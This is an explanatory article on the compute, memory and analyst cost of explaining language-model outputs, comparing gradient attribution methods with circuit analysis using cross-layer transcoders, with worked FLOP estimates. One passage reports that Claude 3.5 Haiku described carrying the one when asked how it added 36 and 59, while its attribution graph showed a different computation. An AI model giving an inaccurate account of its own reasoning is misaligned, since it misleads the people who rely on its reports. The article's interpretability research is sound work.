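# What it costs to explain a large language model: circuit analysis and attribution methods compared

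## Two kinds of explanation and how their costs are counted

A large language model predicts how a text continues, using billions of numbers called parameters. An automatic training process sets these parameters, so no programmer can point to the line of code behind a given output. Researchers can explain an output in two broad ways. Attribution methods score how much each piece of the input contributed to the output. Circuit analysis explains the output by the internal components that produced it and the connections between them. The attribution method that needs the least computation takes roughly as much as running the model twice. Circuit analysis usually involves training a second large network, running a new computation for every prompt, and then having someone read the result for an hour or more.

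### Inside the model

The model first splits text into tokens, which are words, word fragments or special characters, and turns each token into a long list of numbers called its embedding. The length of this list is the model's width. The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, so that the position after "is" can receive information from the position of "Dallas". The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then processes each position separately, using many simple units called neurons. Both parts add their results to a running total at each position, called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the last position's total into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token.

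A forward pass is one trip up the stack. A backward pass starts from a single number at the output, such as the logit of one token, and works back down, using the chain rule of calculus to find how much that number would change if any value lower in the stack changed slightly. These rates of change are called gradients. Developers use them in training to decide how to adjust each parameter. Attribution methods use them only to see what the output depended on, and leave the parameters unchanged.

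Most neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them poor units for a finer explanation. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual explanation, that models represent more concepts than they have neurons. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in the model's internal activity that are active on few inputs and often match a concept a person can name. They find them by training a dictionary, a set of features for one or more layers.

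Dictionaries come in two main kinds. A sparse autoencoder breaks a layer's activity into features and rebuilds that activity from them. A transcoder imitates an MLP's computation by predicting its output from its input. A per-layer transcoder does this for one layer. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), each feature reads from one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trained a CLT with 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model it released in October 2024. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper on method, reports that only about 235 of those features are active on an average token.

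Researchers can use a transcoder to compute an attribution graph for one prompt and one output token. The graph's nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the candidate outputs, and "error nodes" that represent what the transcoder failed to reproduce. Its edges are the linear effects of these nodes on each other, computed with backward passes through a partly frozen copy of the model. Despite the name, an attribution graph belongs to circuit analysis, not to the attribution methods. The raw graph is too large to read, so software prunes it, and an analyst then groups features that play the same role into "supernodes".

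### One prompt, explained twice

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin".

Gradient saliency, the cheapest attribution method, would explain this with one number per token. A common version multiplies each token's embedding by the gradient of the output with respect to it:

score of token i = xᵢ · ∂z/∂xᵢ

Here xᵢ is the embedding of token i and z is the logit of "Austin". *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same product to score how much each token contributes to an internal neuron. Replacing the neuron with the output logit gives a saliency map of the answer. For this prompt the map is a row of about ten numbers, and the high ones would probably fall on "Dallas" and "capital".

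The map is informative, because high scores on "Fact" and the colon would mean something was wrong. But it cannot distinguish between two ways of arriving at "Austin". The model might have memorised the ending from a similar sentence in training, or it might first derive Texas from Dallas and then Austin from Texas. The output depends on "Dallas" and "capital" in both cases, and "Texas" cannot receive a token score because it is not in the prompt.

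In the attribution graph, Lindsey and colleagues found the two-step route, in which "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features. A second path runs from "capital" features to a group they labelled "say a capital", and both paths feed the features that raise the logit of "Austin". They also found direct positive connections from "Dallas" to "Austin". The two-step route and this shortcut coexist, so neither pure memory nor pure inference fully explains the answer.

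Such a graph is a hypothesis about the model, because it describes the dictionary's imitation of it. To test the hypothesis, Lindsey and colleagues changed the activity of whole supernodes in the model itself. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and left "say a capital" largely unaffected; inhibiting "capital" did the reverse. The model produced other state capitals when "Dallas" was suppressed, and completions that were not capitals when "say a capital" was suppressed.

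The most convincing test inhibited the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt and activated "California" features taken from a parallel prompt about Oakland. The output changed to "Sacramento", which would be hard to explain if the "Texas" features were a by-product with no part in the answer. Some of the other tests are weaker evidence, because the technique holds part of the model fixed at the altered values, which guarantees that certain effects on intermediate features agree with the graph. The paper treats changes in the final output as the most important validation. The tests are also coarse, since they change groups of features and check the direction of the effect, while the graph gives a specific number for every edge.

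Other models also use a middle step like Texas. Arora and colleagues note that earlier analyses of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct found very similar two-step circuitry. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) built 100 prompts of the same form, half with a US state as the middle step and half with a country, and ran them on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. Their automated pipeline found a supernode for the middle step in 97 of them, and in two of the other three it missed features that were present. Suppressing the middle-step supernode lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling its activity raised that probability. These prompts were all made to need a middle step, though, so 97 per cent is not an estimate of how often circuit analysis succeeds on an arbitrary prompt.

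The diagram also shows only a small part of the graph. In *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2025) count 1,182 features in a graph of the Dallas prompt at their chosen influence threshold. The public, hand-curated version keeps 22, grouped into five supernodes. Readers of the diagram therefore rely on the curator's judgement about what to leave out.

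The graph leaves out some of what a saliency map includes. Anthropic's method fixes the attention patterns at the values they took on the prompt, so the graph shows what information moved between positions but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question on the year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph for the answer "B" leads back to features that mark the tokens after "(B)" as the correct choice, but it doesn't show how the model determined that 1945 was correct. An ordinary gradient also passes through the attention patterns, so a saliency map reflects their influence, though only as part of a total for each token.

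A saliency map shows which parts of the input the output was sensitive to, while an attribution graph shows the intermediate steps that connected the input to the output. If a user only wants to know whether a model took any notice of a particular sentence in a document, a saliency map may be enough, and a graph would take more work to produce. But a saliency map can't show an auditor whether the model inferred something that appears nowhere in the text.

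### Counting the computation

The unit of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on floating-point numbers. Nearly all of a model's arithmetic is multiplying vectors by matrices of parameters, with each parameter used in one multiplication and one addition per product. A forward pass therefore takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token.

*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a post by the AI company Thinking Machines on more efficient fine-tuning, divides the backward pass into two computations. The first carries the gradient from a layer's output back to its input and takes as many operations as the forward pass. The second computes the gradient for the parameters and takes the same number again. Training requires both, but saliency requires only the first because it doesn't change the parameters.

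- A forward pass alone costs 2 FLOP per parameter per token.
- A forward pass with gradients for activations only costs 4.
- A training pass, with gradients for the weights too, costs 6.

The last figure is a standard rule of thumb. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online guide *How To Scale Your Model*, derives it step by step. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* uses the same two-to-one ratio between backward and forward passes and calls the resulting formula a heuristic.

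The rule leaves out one part of the computation, the comparison of every token with every other token inside attention. This part grows with the square of the prompt's length, so it adds little on short prompts but can exceed the rest of the computation on very long ones.

Turning these rules into numerical estimates requires a model of known size, but developers of leading commercial models generally do not publish their dimensions. All worked estimates here therefore use a hypothetical reference model with 100 layers, a width of 16,384 and 320 billion parameters. These dimensions are consistent with each other. If the MLP has two weight matrices and four times as many neurons as the model is wide, each layer has 8 × 16,384² parameters in the MLP and 4 × 16,384² in attention. That makes 3.2 billion per layer and about 320 billion in all, excluding the vocabulary parameters.

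The reference model is also dense, meaning that every parameter takes part in processing every token. Thinking Machines put the leading models of 2025 at more than a trillion parameters, but a large model may be a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many alternative MLPs. For such a model, the counting rules apply to the parameters a token uses, so a trillion-parameter model can take less compute to run than the reference model. The dense figures for training dictionaries do not apply to a mixture of experts without further assumptions.

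Large FLOP counts are hard to interpret, so it helps to convert them into hours on an Nvidia H100 chip. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a CLT for Gemma 2 2B would take 3.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or roughly 210 H100-hours at 50% efficiency. That is 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per H100-hour, the same rate as in their estimate for a larger Gemma model.

| Operation on the reference model | FLOP per token | H100-hours per million tokens |
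|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | 6.4 × 10¹¹ | 0.36 |
| Forward pass and activation gradients | 1.28 × 10¹² | 0.71 |
| Training pass | 1.92 × 10¹² | 1.07 |

The attention computation that the rule omits would add about 1% on a prompt of 1,000 tokens and would equal all the rest at around 98,000 tokens. The table is therefore a poor guide to the compute needed to explain an answer about a whole book.

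### The cost of a usable explanation

Fixed costs occur once per model, however many explanations follow. The main one is training a dictionary, which Ameisen and colleagues describe as a significant up-front expense that is spread over later circuit work. Marginal costs are the computation and analyst time that each further explanation adds. Many attempts at circuit analysis fail, and the total cost includes those attempts too.

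Suppose that a dictionary costs D. Each attempt to explain an output then costs G in computation and A in the analyst's time, and a share s of the attempts succeeds. After n attempts the total bill is D + n(G + A), and the number of usable explanations, M, is s × n. Dividing the bill by M gives

cost per usable explanation = D/M + (G + A)/s

All the terms have to be in one unit, normally money, so H100-hours need a rental price and analyst hours a wage.

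In the formula, only the dictionary's share of the cost per explanation falls as the number of usable explanations grows. If a dictionary costs $1 million, it adds $10,000 to the cost of each explanation when there are 100 usable ones, and $10 when there are 100,000. If attempts cost $200 each and one in four succeeds, they add $800 per usable explanation however many there are, and only cheaper attempts or a better success rate will reduce that. The dollar figures are made up, but the success rate matches the result reported by Lindsey and colleagues, who found satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

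M is the easiest number to be too optimistic about, because a dictionary belongs to one model. When the developer replaces that model, the count starts again with a new D. The formula also assumes that a failed attempt takes as much work as a successful one, which is probably too harsh, because an analyst can abandon a hopeless graph early. The value of s depends on what the analyst considers satisfying.

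For gradient saliency, D is zero, G is one forward and one backward pass, and A can be close to zero. The value of s is harder to assign, because the computation always returns a map but the question determines whether that map is usable. If the question is which words mattered, s may be high, although a map can mislead and needs checking. For the question of whether the model used Texas as an intermediate step, s is zero and the formula has no finite answer.

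## What gradient attribution costs on a large model

To make a saliency map, a developer first chooses the output to explain, usually the logit or log-probability of a token the model produced. The model then runs forward over the prompt while the software stores the values needed for the backward pass. The backward pass computes the gradient of the chosen output with respect to the input embeddings. On the reference model, this gives 16,384 numbers for each input token, one per entry of its embedding.

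The last step reduces those numbers to one score. The length of the gradient vector measures sensitivity but has no sign. Multiplying the gradient by the embedding gives a signed score, as in the Dallas example. A third version multiplies the gradient by the difference between the token's embedding and that of a neutral token, which estimates how the output would change if the neutral token replaced the original. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) applies this version to a reward model, a network that grades another model's answers, to divide the grade among the answer's tokens. The estimate takes one forward and one backward pass for all N tokens, whereas replacing them one at a time would take N forward passes.

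For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the reference model needs

4 × 3.2 × 10¹¹ × 1,000 ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP

That is 2.6 seconds of computation on one H100, which costs less than a cent even at a rental price of $10 an hour. But arithmetic is not the only expense in computing saliency.

### Memory, software and long answers

In the usual 16-bit format each parameter takes two bytes, so the reference model's weights take up 640 GB. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so the weights alone would completely fill eight chips, and in practice the 2.6 seconds of work would be spread over perhaps two servers of eight chips each.

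The backward pass also needs memory for values saved from the forward pass. Carrying a gradient back through a fixed matrix requires only the matrix, but carrying it through a neuron's curved activation function requires the neuron's input from the forward pass. For the reference model, the saved values amount to roughly ten vectors of the model's width per layer and token: two for the normalisation steps, four for attention and four for the neurons. This comes to 33 MB per token, 33 GB for 1,000 tokens and 3.3 TB for 100,000.

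Developers can reduce this memory by storing only each layer's input and running the layer forward again when the backward pass reaches it. On the 1,000-token prompt, this cuts the stored values to about 3.3 GB but raises the computation from 4 to 6 FLOP per parameter per token, for a total of 3.8 seconds. They also have to switch off the gradients for the weights, which would otherwise take up another 640 GB.

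Serving software, which runs a model for its users, usually computes no gradients. To free memory for more users' conversations, it discards a layer's intermediate values once the next layer has used them, keeping only the attention keys and values it needs to generate more text. Many of its fastest routines also lack the backward pass that gradients require. So a developer who wants saliency maps will normally load a second copy of the model in research software. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, ran their comparison on openly available models with Inseq, an open-source attribution library.

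That second copy can cost far more than the computation. Someone who reserves 16 H100s for an hour pays for 16 H100-hours, whether they make one map or the 22,500 that could in theory be computed in that time. Each saliency map is therefore cheap for a team with a steady queue of requests but expensive for someone who wants only one.

Quantisation shrinks the copy by storing each weight in fewer bits. At four bits, the reference model's weights take 160 GB. Gradients can still pass through them because the software converts the weights back to higher precision as it multiplies. Huang and Chan ran a 70-billion-parameter Llama model in this form on a single 80 GB A100, the H100's predecessor. Rounded activations are harder to handle because a rounding step is flat almost everywhere and so has a gradient of zero. The developer then has to ignore the rounding when computing gradients. If users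 got their answers from the 16-bit version, a map of the 4-bit version explains a closely related model, not the one they used.

Long answers increase the computation much more. Suppose the reference model is given 1,000 tokens and generates 5,000. Computing a separate attribution map for every output token takes one shared forward pass and 5,000 backward passes, each over 3,500 tokens on average. The total is about 1.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 6.2 H100-hours, which is nearly 3,000 times the computation of running the model once over the same text.

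Batching shortens the waiting time. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) describes sending B targets backward together, which reduces n backward passes to about n/B. The chip still does the same multiplications for each target, but it spends less time idle between them.

A developer who wants only one attribution map for the whole answer doesn't need a separate backward pass for each token. Gradients add up, so the developer can sum the log-probabilities of all 5,000 tokens and run one backward pass from that sum, which takes about 15 seconds. But a word that made one part of the answer more likely and another part less likely can then get a score near zero.

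### What the more elaborate methods add

Some attribution methods use more than one backward pass because a single gradient can miss inputs that matter. Suppose a prompt mentions the same fact twice and one mention is enough for the answer. Let the output be min(1, x₁ + x₂), where each x is 1 if its mention is present and 0 if it is absent. With both present, the output is 1, and a slight change in either x leaves it at 1, so both gradients are zero. Deleting one mention also leaves the output at 1, but deleting both reduces it to 0.

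Integrated gradients deals with this by averaging the gradient along a path from an uninformative baseline x′ to the real input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The baseline is often the embedding of a padding token, as in *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* (2026). With a baseline of zero, each mention in the example scores 0.5. Software approximates the integral with m points along the path, each of which requires a forward and a backward pass. For a model with P parameters and a prompt of N tokens, the passes take 4mPN FLOP in total. With 16 points, the computation takes 41 seconds on the reference model for the 1,000-token prompt.

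Layer-wise relevance propagation takes a single backward pass, but with different rules. It shares out the output's value among the inputs of each layer, aiming to keep the total constant on the way down. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024, adapts this to transformers. Attention multiplies attention weights by the values they select, and *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains that AttnLRP gives half the relevance to each factor. An older variant, by the account in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025), sends no relevance through the attention weights at all. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) writes the result in a form close to ordinary saliency:

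R(x) = x ⊙ ∇̃z

The symbol ⊙ means entrywise multiplication, and ∇̃z is a gradient with modified rules at the non-linear steps. The computation therefore still takes about 4PN FLOP. The extra work is in programming, because the AttnLRP toolbox replaces the backward function of every layer, and someone has to work out rules for any new kind of layer.

Perturbation methods remove or replace parts of the input and record how the output changes, using only forward passes. Removing 1,000 tokens one by one takes 1,000 forward passes. On the reference model, that is 21 minutes of H100 computation, 500 times as much as saliency needs. It would still give both mentions in the example a score of zero.

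Shapley values solve that problem by averaging over all the combinations in which a part could be present. The formula comes from game theory, where it divides a joint gain among players:

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of parts, S runs over every set of parts that excludes part i, and v(S) is the output when only the parts in S are present. An exact calculation needs 2ⁿ forward passes. For a 20-sentence prompt, that is more than a million passes, or about 370 H100-hours on the reference model if the software masks the missing sentences and leaves the length unchanged. By Ameisen and colleagues' estimate, training a cross-layer transcoder on Gemma 2 2B would take fewer H100-hours. In practice, everyone samples instead of computing every set. Gradient Shapley methods use gradients at several points between a baseline and the input, which brings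 the compute back down to that of integrated gradients.

*ContextCite* (2024) is a perturbation method that needs less compute. It removes random sets of passages, measures how the probability of the original response changes, and fits a linear model with few non-zero weights to the results. Those weights are the scores. It worked with 32 model calls and improved with 64 to 256. On the reference model, 32 calls take 41 seconds, the same as 16 steps of integrated gradients, because a forward pass takes half as long as a forward and backward pass. The method covers a whole response at once and needs no access to the language model's weights, so it can run on ordinary serving software. But it needs the probability of a response that the caller supplies, which not every commercial interface returns.

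Asking the model to explain itself needs even less access. If the reference model rereads the 1,000 tokens and writes a 200-token explanation, the calculation gives about 1.5 seconds. This is a slight underestimate, because generating tokens one at a time uses a chip less efficiently than reading a prompt. This is the only one of these methods that gives an explanation in plain English, but the explanation is newly generated text and may not describe the computation that produced the answer. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the standard method of carrying the one. Its attribution graph instead showed parallel paths, one estimating the sum and another working out the last digit.

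| Method, for one target and 1,000 input tokens | Passes through the model | H100 computation | Needs the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-explanation of 200 tokens | 1 forward, then generation | 1.5 seconds | No |
| Gradient saliency | 1 forward, 1 backward | 2.6 seconds | Yes |
| AttnLRP | 1 forward, 1 modified backward | 2.6 seconds | Yes |
| Integrated gradients, 16 steps | 16 forward, 16 backward | 41 seconds | Yes |
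| ContextCite, 32 calls | 32 forward | 41 seconds | No |
| ContextCite, 256 calls | 256 forward | 5.5 minutes | No |
| Removing each token in turn | 1,000 forward | 21 minutes | No |

All these methods score input tokens. Attribution patching applies the gradient shortcut to a model's internal components and belongs with circuit analysis.

### Measured runtimes

Compute and memory limit what researchers run, even on small models. For their models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, Huang and Chan chose 16 steps of integrated gradients to balance stable scores against memory use. ReAGent, which uses a second language model to suggest replacement words, probes the model repeatedly and needs much more compute than gradients or attention, so they had to choose a setting they had enough compute to run. Value Zeroing, which blanks one token's representation at a time inside the model, also takes a lot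 of compute because it needs many forward passes.

Some methods skip the backward pass. *Attention with Dependency Parsing Augmentation for Fine-Grained Attribution* (2024) computes scores from the attention weights alone. Its method averaged 265 milliseconds per output span on a long-context dataset, running a 4-bit model with 7 billion parameters on a single consumer graphics card.

Gradient attribution takes far longer on reasoning models, which write thousands of tokens before they answer. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a time of over 10 hours for integrated gradients to explain one output of 5,000 tokens when the software explains each token separately. Information Flow Routes, the fastest existing method in the comparison, took over 38 minutes at that length. On longer texts, integrated gradients and the perturbation method ran out of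 memory on a machine with 400 GB of GPU memory.

The paper's own method, FlashTrace, took under 20 seconds because it changes the order of the sums. The vector that a source token contributes through attention is the same for every later token that attends to it, and only the attention weight differs. FlashTrace adds up the weights for the whole answer first and computes each vector once, so the work no longer grows with the number of output tokens multiplied by the context length. The result is an approximation. On a set of multi-step questions, an exhaustive token-by-token version took 11.2 seconds against 0.72 for FlashTrace, and scored about 10% better on one faithfulness test and 6% better on another. FlashTrace saves hours only on very long outputs.

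*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar speed while staying closer to backpropagation. It runs the model on the real prompt and on a copy with the tokens of interest masked, then makes one backward pass. Where ordinary backpropagation uses a function's slope at one point, DeltaTrace uses the slope of the straight line between the function's values in the two runs. The token scores therefore add up exactly to the difference that masking made. For 16 examples on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, DeltaTrace took 11.4 seconds and FlashTrace took 12.2. DeltaTrace's peak memory was 18.76 GB, including roughly 16 GB for the model's weights. With 40 times the parameters and the same efficiency, its time per example would rise from 0.7 seconds to just under half a minute.

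### How far to trust the scores

The best-known doubts about saliency maps come from tests on image classifiers. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained networks with random ones, either all at once or one layer at a time, and compared the maps before and after. They also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. A map that hardly changes in these tests can't reflect what the network learned. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the methods fully passed, one of which was plain gradients. Guided backpropagation, which produces sharper pictures by discarding negative gradients, failed.

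*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes part of this, showing experimentally that the outcome of the weight test depends on the data. When images contained two objects and only one determined the label, both plain and guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. This weakens the case against guided backpropagation, but it doesn't help much with language models, because a method can pass either version of the test and still misidentify which words in a long prompt mattered.

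Bilodeau and colleagues make a more general objection in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; journal version 2024). It applies to methods that are both complete (the scores sum to the difference between the output and a baseline output) and linear (the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores), including integrated gradients and Shapley values. When a model has only one input, completeness alone fixes the score. If the output is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the actual input, the score is 1, whether the function is rising, flat or falling at that input. The theorem extends this to many inputs. For any score and any chosen behaviour near the input, some sufficiently flexible model has both, so someone who sees only the score can do no better than guess how the model responds to small changes.

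The theorem is about what some model could do, and trained language models may be better behaved. It also doesn't apply to plain gradients, which are not complete and do give the local slope. Plain gradients are therefore the safer method for describing a model's behaviour near one input, and they also take less compute.

Later work finds problems with correlated inputs, which are very common in language. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) criticises Bilodeau and colleagues for relying on complicated functions, and proves that ordinary attribution fails even on very simple ones when a single group of inputs is correlated. It proposes scoring groups of inputs instead. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once when equally good models can rank the inputs differently. This matters to someone who wants a ranking to hold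 across retrained models, but a developer explaining one answer from one fixed language model doesn't need that kind of stability.

The measurements on language models are more worrying than the theorems. Huang and Chan blank out words at random, with high-scoring words more likely to be kept, and measure how well the model's prediction is preserved. In an older version of this test, on film reviews, random scores did better than saliency because they kept 80 words on average and saliency kept 21. Huang and Chan corrected this by making every method keep the same share of words. Saliency then averaged 0.500 and 0.467 on the two models they tested, against 0.427 and 0.365 for random scores. Value Zeroing, despite its many forward passes, scored 0.495 and 0.463.

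So the extra computation did not improve the results on that test, and saliency itself helped only a little. Most methods beat random scores only when more than half of the words remained. In the reverse test, which removes the high-scoring words, saliency did better than random scores on one model and slightly worse on the other.

Integrated gradients has a problem specific to language models, which tend to direct a lot of attention to the first few tokens whatever those tokens are. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) shows an example where integrated gradients gives these tokens most of the credit and obscures the word that decided the answer. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, also find that it puts more weight on an irrelevant story than on the passage containing the answer. Their evidence is hard to use because their benchmark results contradict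 their definitions. They define the scores for a passage to sum to one, so HETA's non-negative scores could earn at most 1 on the benchmark, but their table reports up to 5.1 for HETA. The labels for the right answers also came from two language models.

Reasoning models bring a different difficulty. Pan and colleagues applied AttnLRP to correct answers from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. The reasoning tokens took about 80% of the total score, rising to over 90% as the reasoning got longer. The share of the truly relevant prompt tokens that appeared in the top tenth of the ranking was 26% when the model answered directly and under 10% when it reasoned first. The map is not exactly wrong, because the final answer does depend on the last line of reasoning. It just stops short of the prompt, which is usually what the person wanted to know about. FlashTrace goes on to explain the important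 reasoning tokens in turn, at the price of another pass. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) does so more thoroughly, attributing every generated token to all earlier ones, and so pays the full price of repetition. (Its graphs connect tokens and have no internal features in them.)

DeltaTrace has the best recent results. Liang and colleagues report that it scored best of seven methods on 10 of 13 tasks in a deletion test, which masks the highest-scoring tokens first and measures how quickly the response becomes improbable. This test favors DeltaTrace, which computes its scores by masking tokens with the same end-of-sequence marker that the test uses. DeltaTrace also did well at finding the sentences that annotators had marked as evidence, where it doesn't have that advantage.

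Even so, the two kinds of test can give opposite results. On 48 questions that required combining facts from several passages, AttnLRP was the best of the seven methods at finding all the supporting facts, scoring 87.5%, but the worst on the deletion test. Annotators mark what a reader would need, while the deletion test measures what affects the model's output, which may change in odd ways when the text is full of end-of-sequence markers. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues more generally that gradients fail to predict the effect of real changes to the input, and that perturbation methods use inputs unlike anything in the model's training data. The paper promotes models built to avoid both problems, so its criticism is not disinterested, but the results above support it.

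Anyone who relies on a particular map should therefore check it on the prompt in question. Checking it with a 20-step deletion test takes 21 forward passes, or 27 seconds on the reference model. That is about ten times as long as computing the saliency map and two thirds as long as running ContextCite.

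## Training feature dictionaries on every layer

Gradient saliency works on a model as soon as someone has its weights. An attribution graph first needs a feature dictionary that covers every MLP layer, because a step in an uncovered layer can't appear in the graph as a feature. Training the dictionary is the fixed cost D in the formula for the cost per usable explanation. D depends heavily on whether each feature writes to one layer or to many.

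### From features to FLOP

The developer begins by running the model over billions of tokens of text and recording, at every layer, what goes into the MLP and what comes out. The dictionary then learns to predict the outputs from the inputs while keeping few features active. For a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), Ameisen and colleagues minimise the sum of two terms. One is the squared error of the predictions, added up over all layers. The other is a penalty on active features:

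penalty = λ Σᵢ tanh(c · ‖Wᵢ‖ · aᵢ)

Here aᵢ is the activity of feature i, ‖Wᵢ‖ is the length of the vector formed by concatenating all its output vectors, and λ and c are constants that the developer sets. An inactive feature adds nothing to the penalty.

The number of parameters follows from the wiring. Each feature has one encoder vector, which reads from the feature's own layer and has as many entries as the model is wide. It also has one decoder vector for that layer and one for each later layer. In a model with L layers, a feature in the first layer therefore has L decoder vectors and a feature in the last layer has one, which averages out at about L/2. With F features in total and a model of width d,

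parameters ≈ F × d × (1 + L/2)

Training on T tokens then takes about 6 × parameters × T FLOP, by the same rule as for any other network.

Ameisen and colleagues published compute estimates for CLTs on two of Google's Gemma 2 models, so it is possible to check the formula.

| Model | Layers | Width | Features | Tokens | Formula (FLOP) | Anthropic's estimate (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 26 | 2,304 | 2 million | 1 billion | 3.9 × 10²⁰ | 3.8 × 10²⁰ |
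| Gemma 2 9B | 42 | 3,584 | 5 million | 3 billion | 7.1 × 10²¹ | 6.9 × 10²¹ |

The results agree to within about 3%, so Anthropic evidently counts in much the same way. But its H100-hour estimates (3,844 for the 9B model) assume 50% efficiency and were not measured from actual runs.

*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source library for training CLTs and reports a timed run on Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers and a width of 2,048. Training 65,536 features per layer on 300 million tokens took 17 hours on eight H100s, or 136 H100-hours. The formula gives 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which would take 19 H100-hours at 50% efficiency, so the real run took about seven times as long as estimated.

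Communication between chips probably explains part of the difference. Ameisen and colleagues split the features of a CLT among many chips, so after each batch the chips add up their partial predictions for every layer. Each chip does as much arithmetic as it would for a per-layer transcoder but sends L times as much data over the network. Single-layer dictionaries are easier to run fast. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) reached about 51% of peak speed with a sparse autoencoder on eight of Google's TPU chips. The H100-hours for CLTs below are therefore closer to a minimum than to a forecast.

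Training a CLT for a very small model takes little compute. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes a CLT with 589,824 features, trained on 100 million tokens, for GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model from 2019. By the formula, training it takes about one H100-hour of arithmetic.

Training compute grows faster than the number of features. Ameisen and colleagues increased the number of training steps almost in proportion to the number of features, so a dictionary twice as large takes nearly four times the compute. Deeper models also need more compute, because each feature has more layers to write to.

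### An illustrative bill for the reference model

Suppose a developer trains a CLT with 100 million features for the reference model, using 16 billion tokens. Anthropic's largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features and used about the same number of training tokens. The 100 million figure is a guess, so everything that follows from it is illustrative.

The CLT would have 10⁸ × 16,384 × 51 ≈ 8.4 × 10¹³ parameters, about 260 times as many as the model it explains. Training would take

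6 × 8.4 × 10¹³ × 1.6 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

or about 4.5 million H100-hours. The same computation would produce over six billion saliency maps for prompts of 1,000 tokens. If the developer had trained the reference model itself on 15 trillion tokens, the CLT would add more than a quarter to that bill.

Memory is a separate problem. In 16-bit format, the CLT's weights take up 167 TB. Training also has to store gradients and the optimiser's running averages, which commonly brings the total to 16 bytes per parameter. That makes 1.3 PB (1,300 TB), the full memory of about 16,700 H100s. A cluster of that size could do the arithmetic in 11 days, but a developer with 1,000 chips couldn't make up the difference by training for 17 times as long, because the CLT wouldn't fit in the chips' memory.

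The recorded activity also takes disk space. Storing one vector of 16,384 numbers at two bytes each, for each of 16 billion tokens, takes about 0.5 PB per layer, or 52 PB for all 100 layers. Training needs both the MLP inputs and the outputs the dictionaries should predict, so the total is 105 PB.

Whether to store the activations depends on how many dictionaries will be trained on them. Lieberum and colleagues, who were training many small dictionaries on the same data, calculated that keeping activations on disk for 10 to 100 days typically costs at least ten times less than regenerating them once. Running Gemma 2 9B on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as training one of their 131,000-feature sparse autoencoders on that token, so rerunning the model for every dictionary would have multiplied the cost.

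With a large CLT, the balance is reversed. Running the reference model over 16 billion tokens takes about 5,700 H100-hours, roughly a thousandth of the arithmetic for the CLT. A developer who planned a single training run could generate the activations as needed and discard them. They would still need a large buffer to shuffle the data, since Ameisen and colleagues found that a CLT turns out significantly worse if the training data keeps its original token order.

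Compression also helps. Draye and colleagues cut the stored activations for their Llama run from about 20 TB to about 4 TB by rounding each number to eight bits and then compressing the result. The rounding introduced a reconstruction error of 12.5%, which isn't negligible beside the error of the dictionaries themselves. Anthropic's largest Haiku CLT, for example, had a normalised error of 21.7%, although the two figures may not be on the same scale.

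The bill covers one successful run. It leaves out trial runs with other settings and the later work of naming the features.

### What developers have trained so far

Gemma Scope, which Google DeepMind released in 2024, is a set of more than 400 sparse autoencoders with over 30 million features in total. It covers every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, at three points in each layer, but only three layers of the 27B model. Lieberum and colleagues estimate that training it took over 20% as much compute as training GPT-3. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens imply about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, so Gemma Scope took at least 6 × 10²² FLOP, or 35,000 H100-hours.

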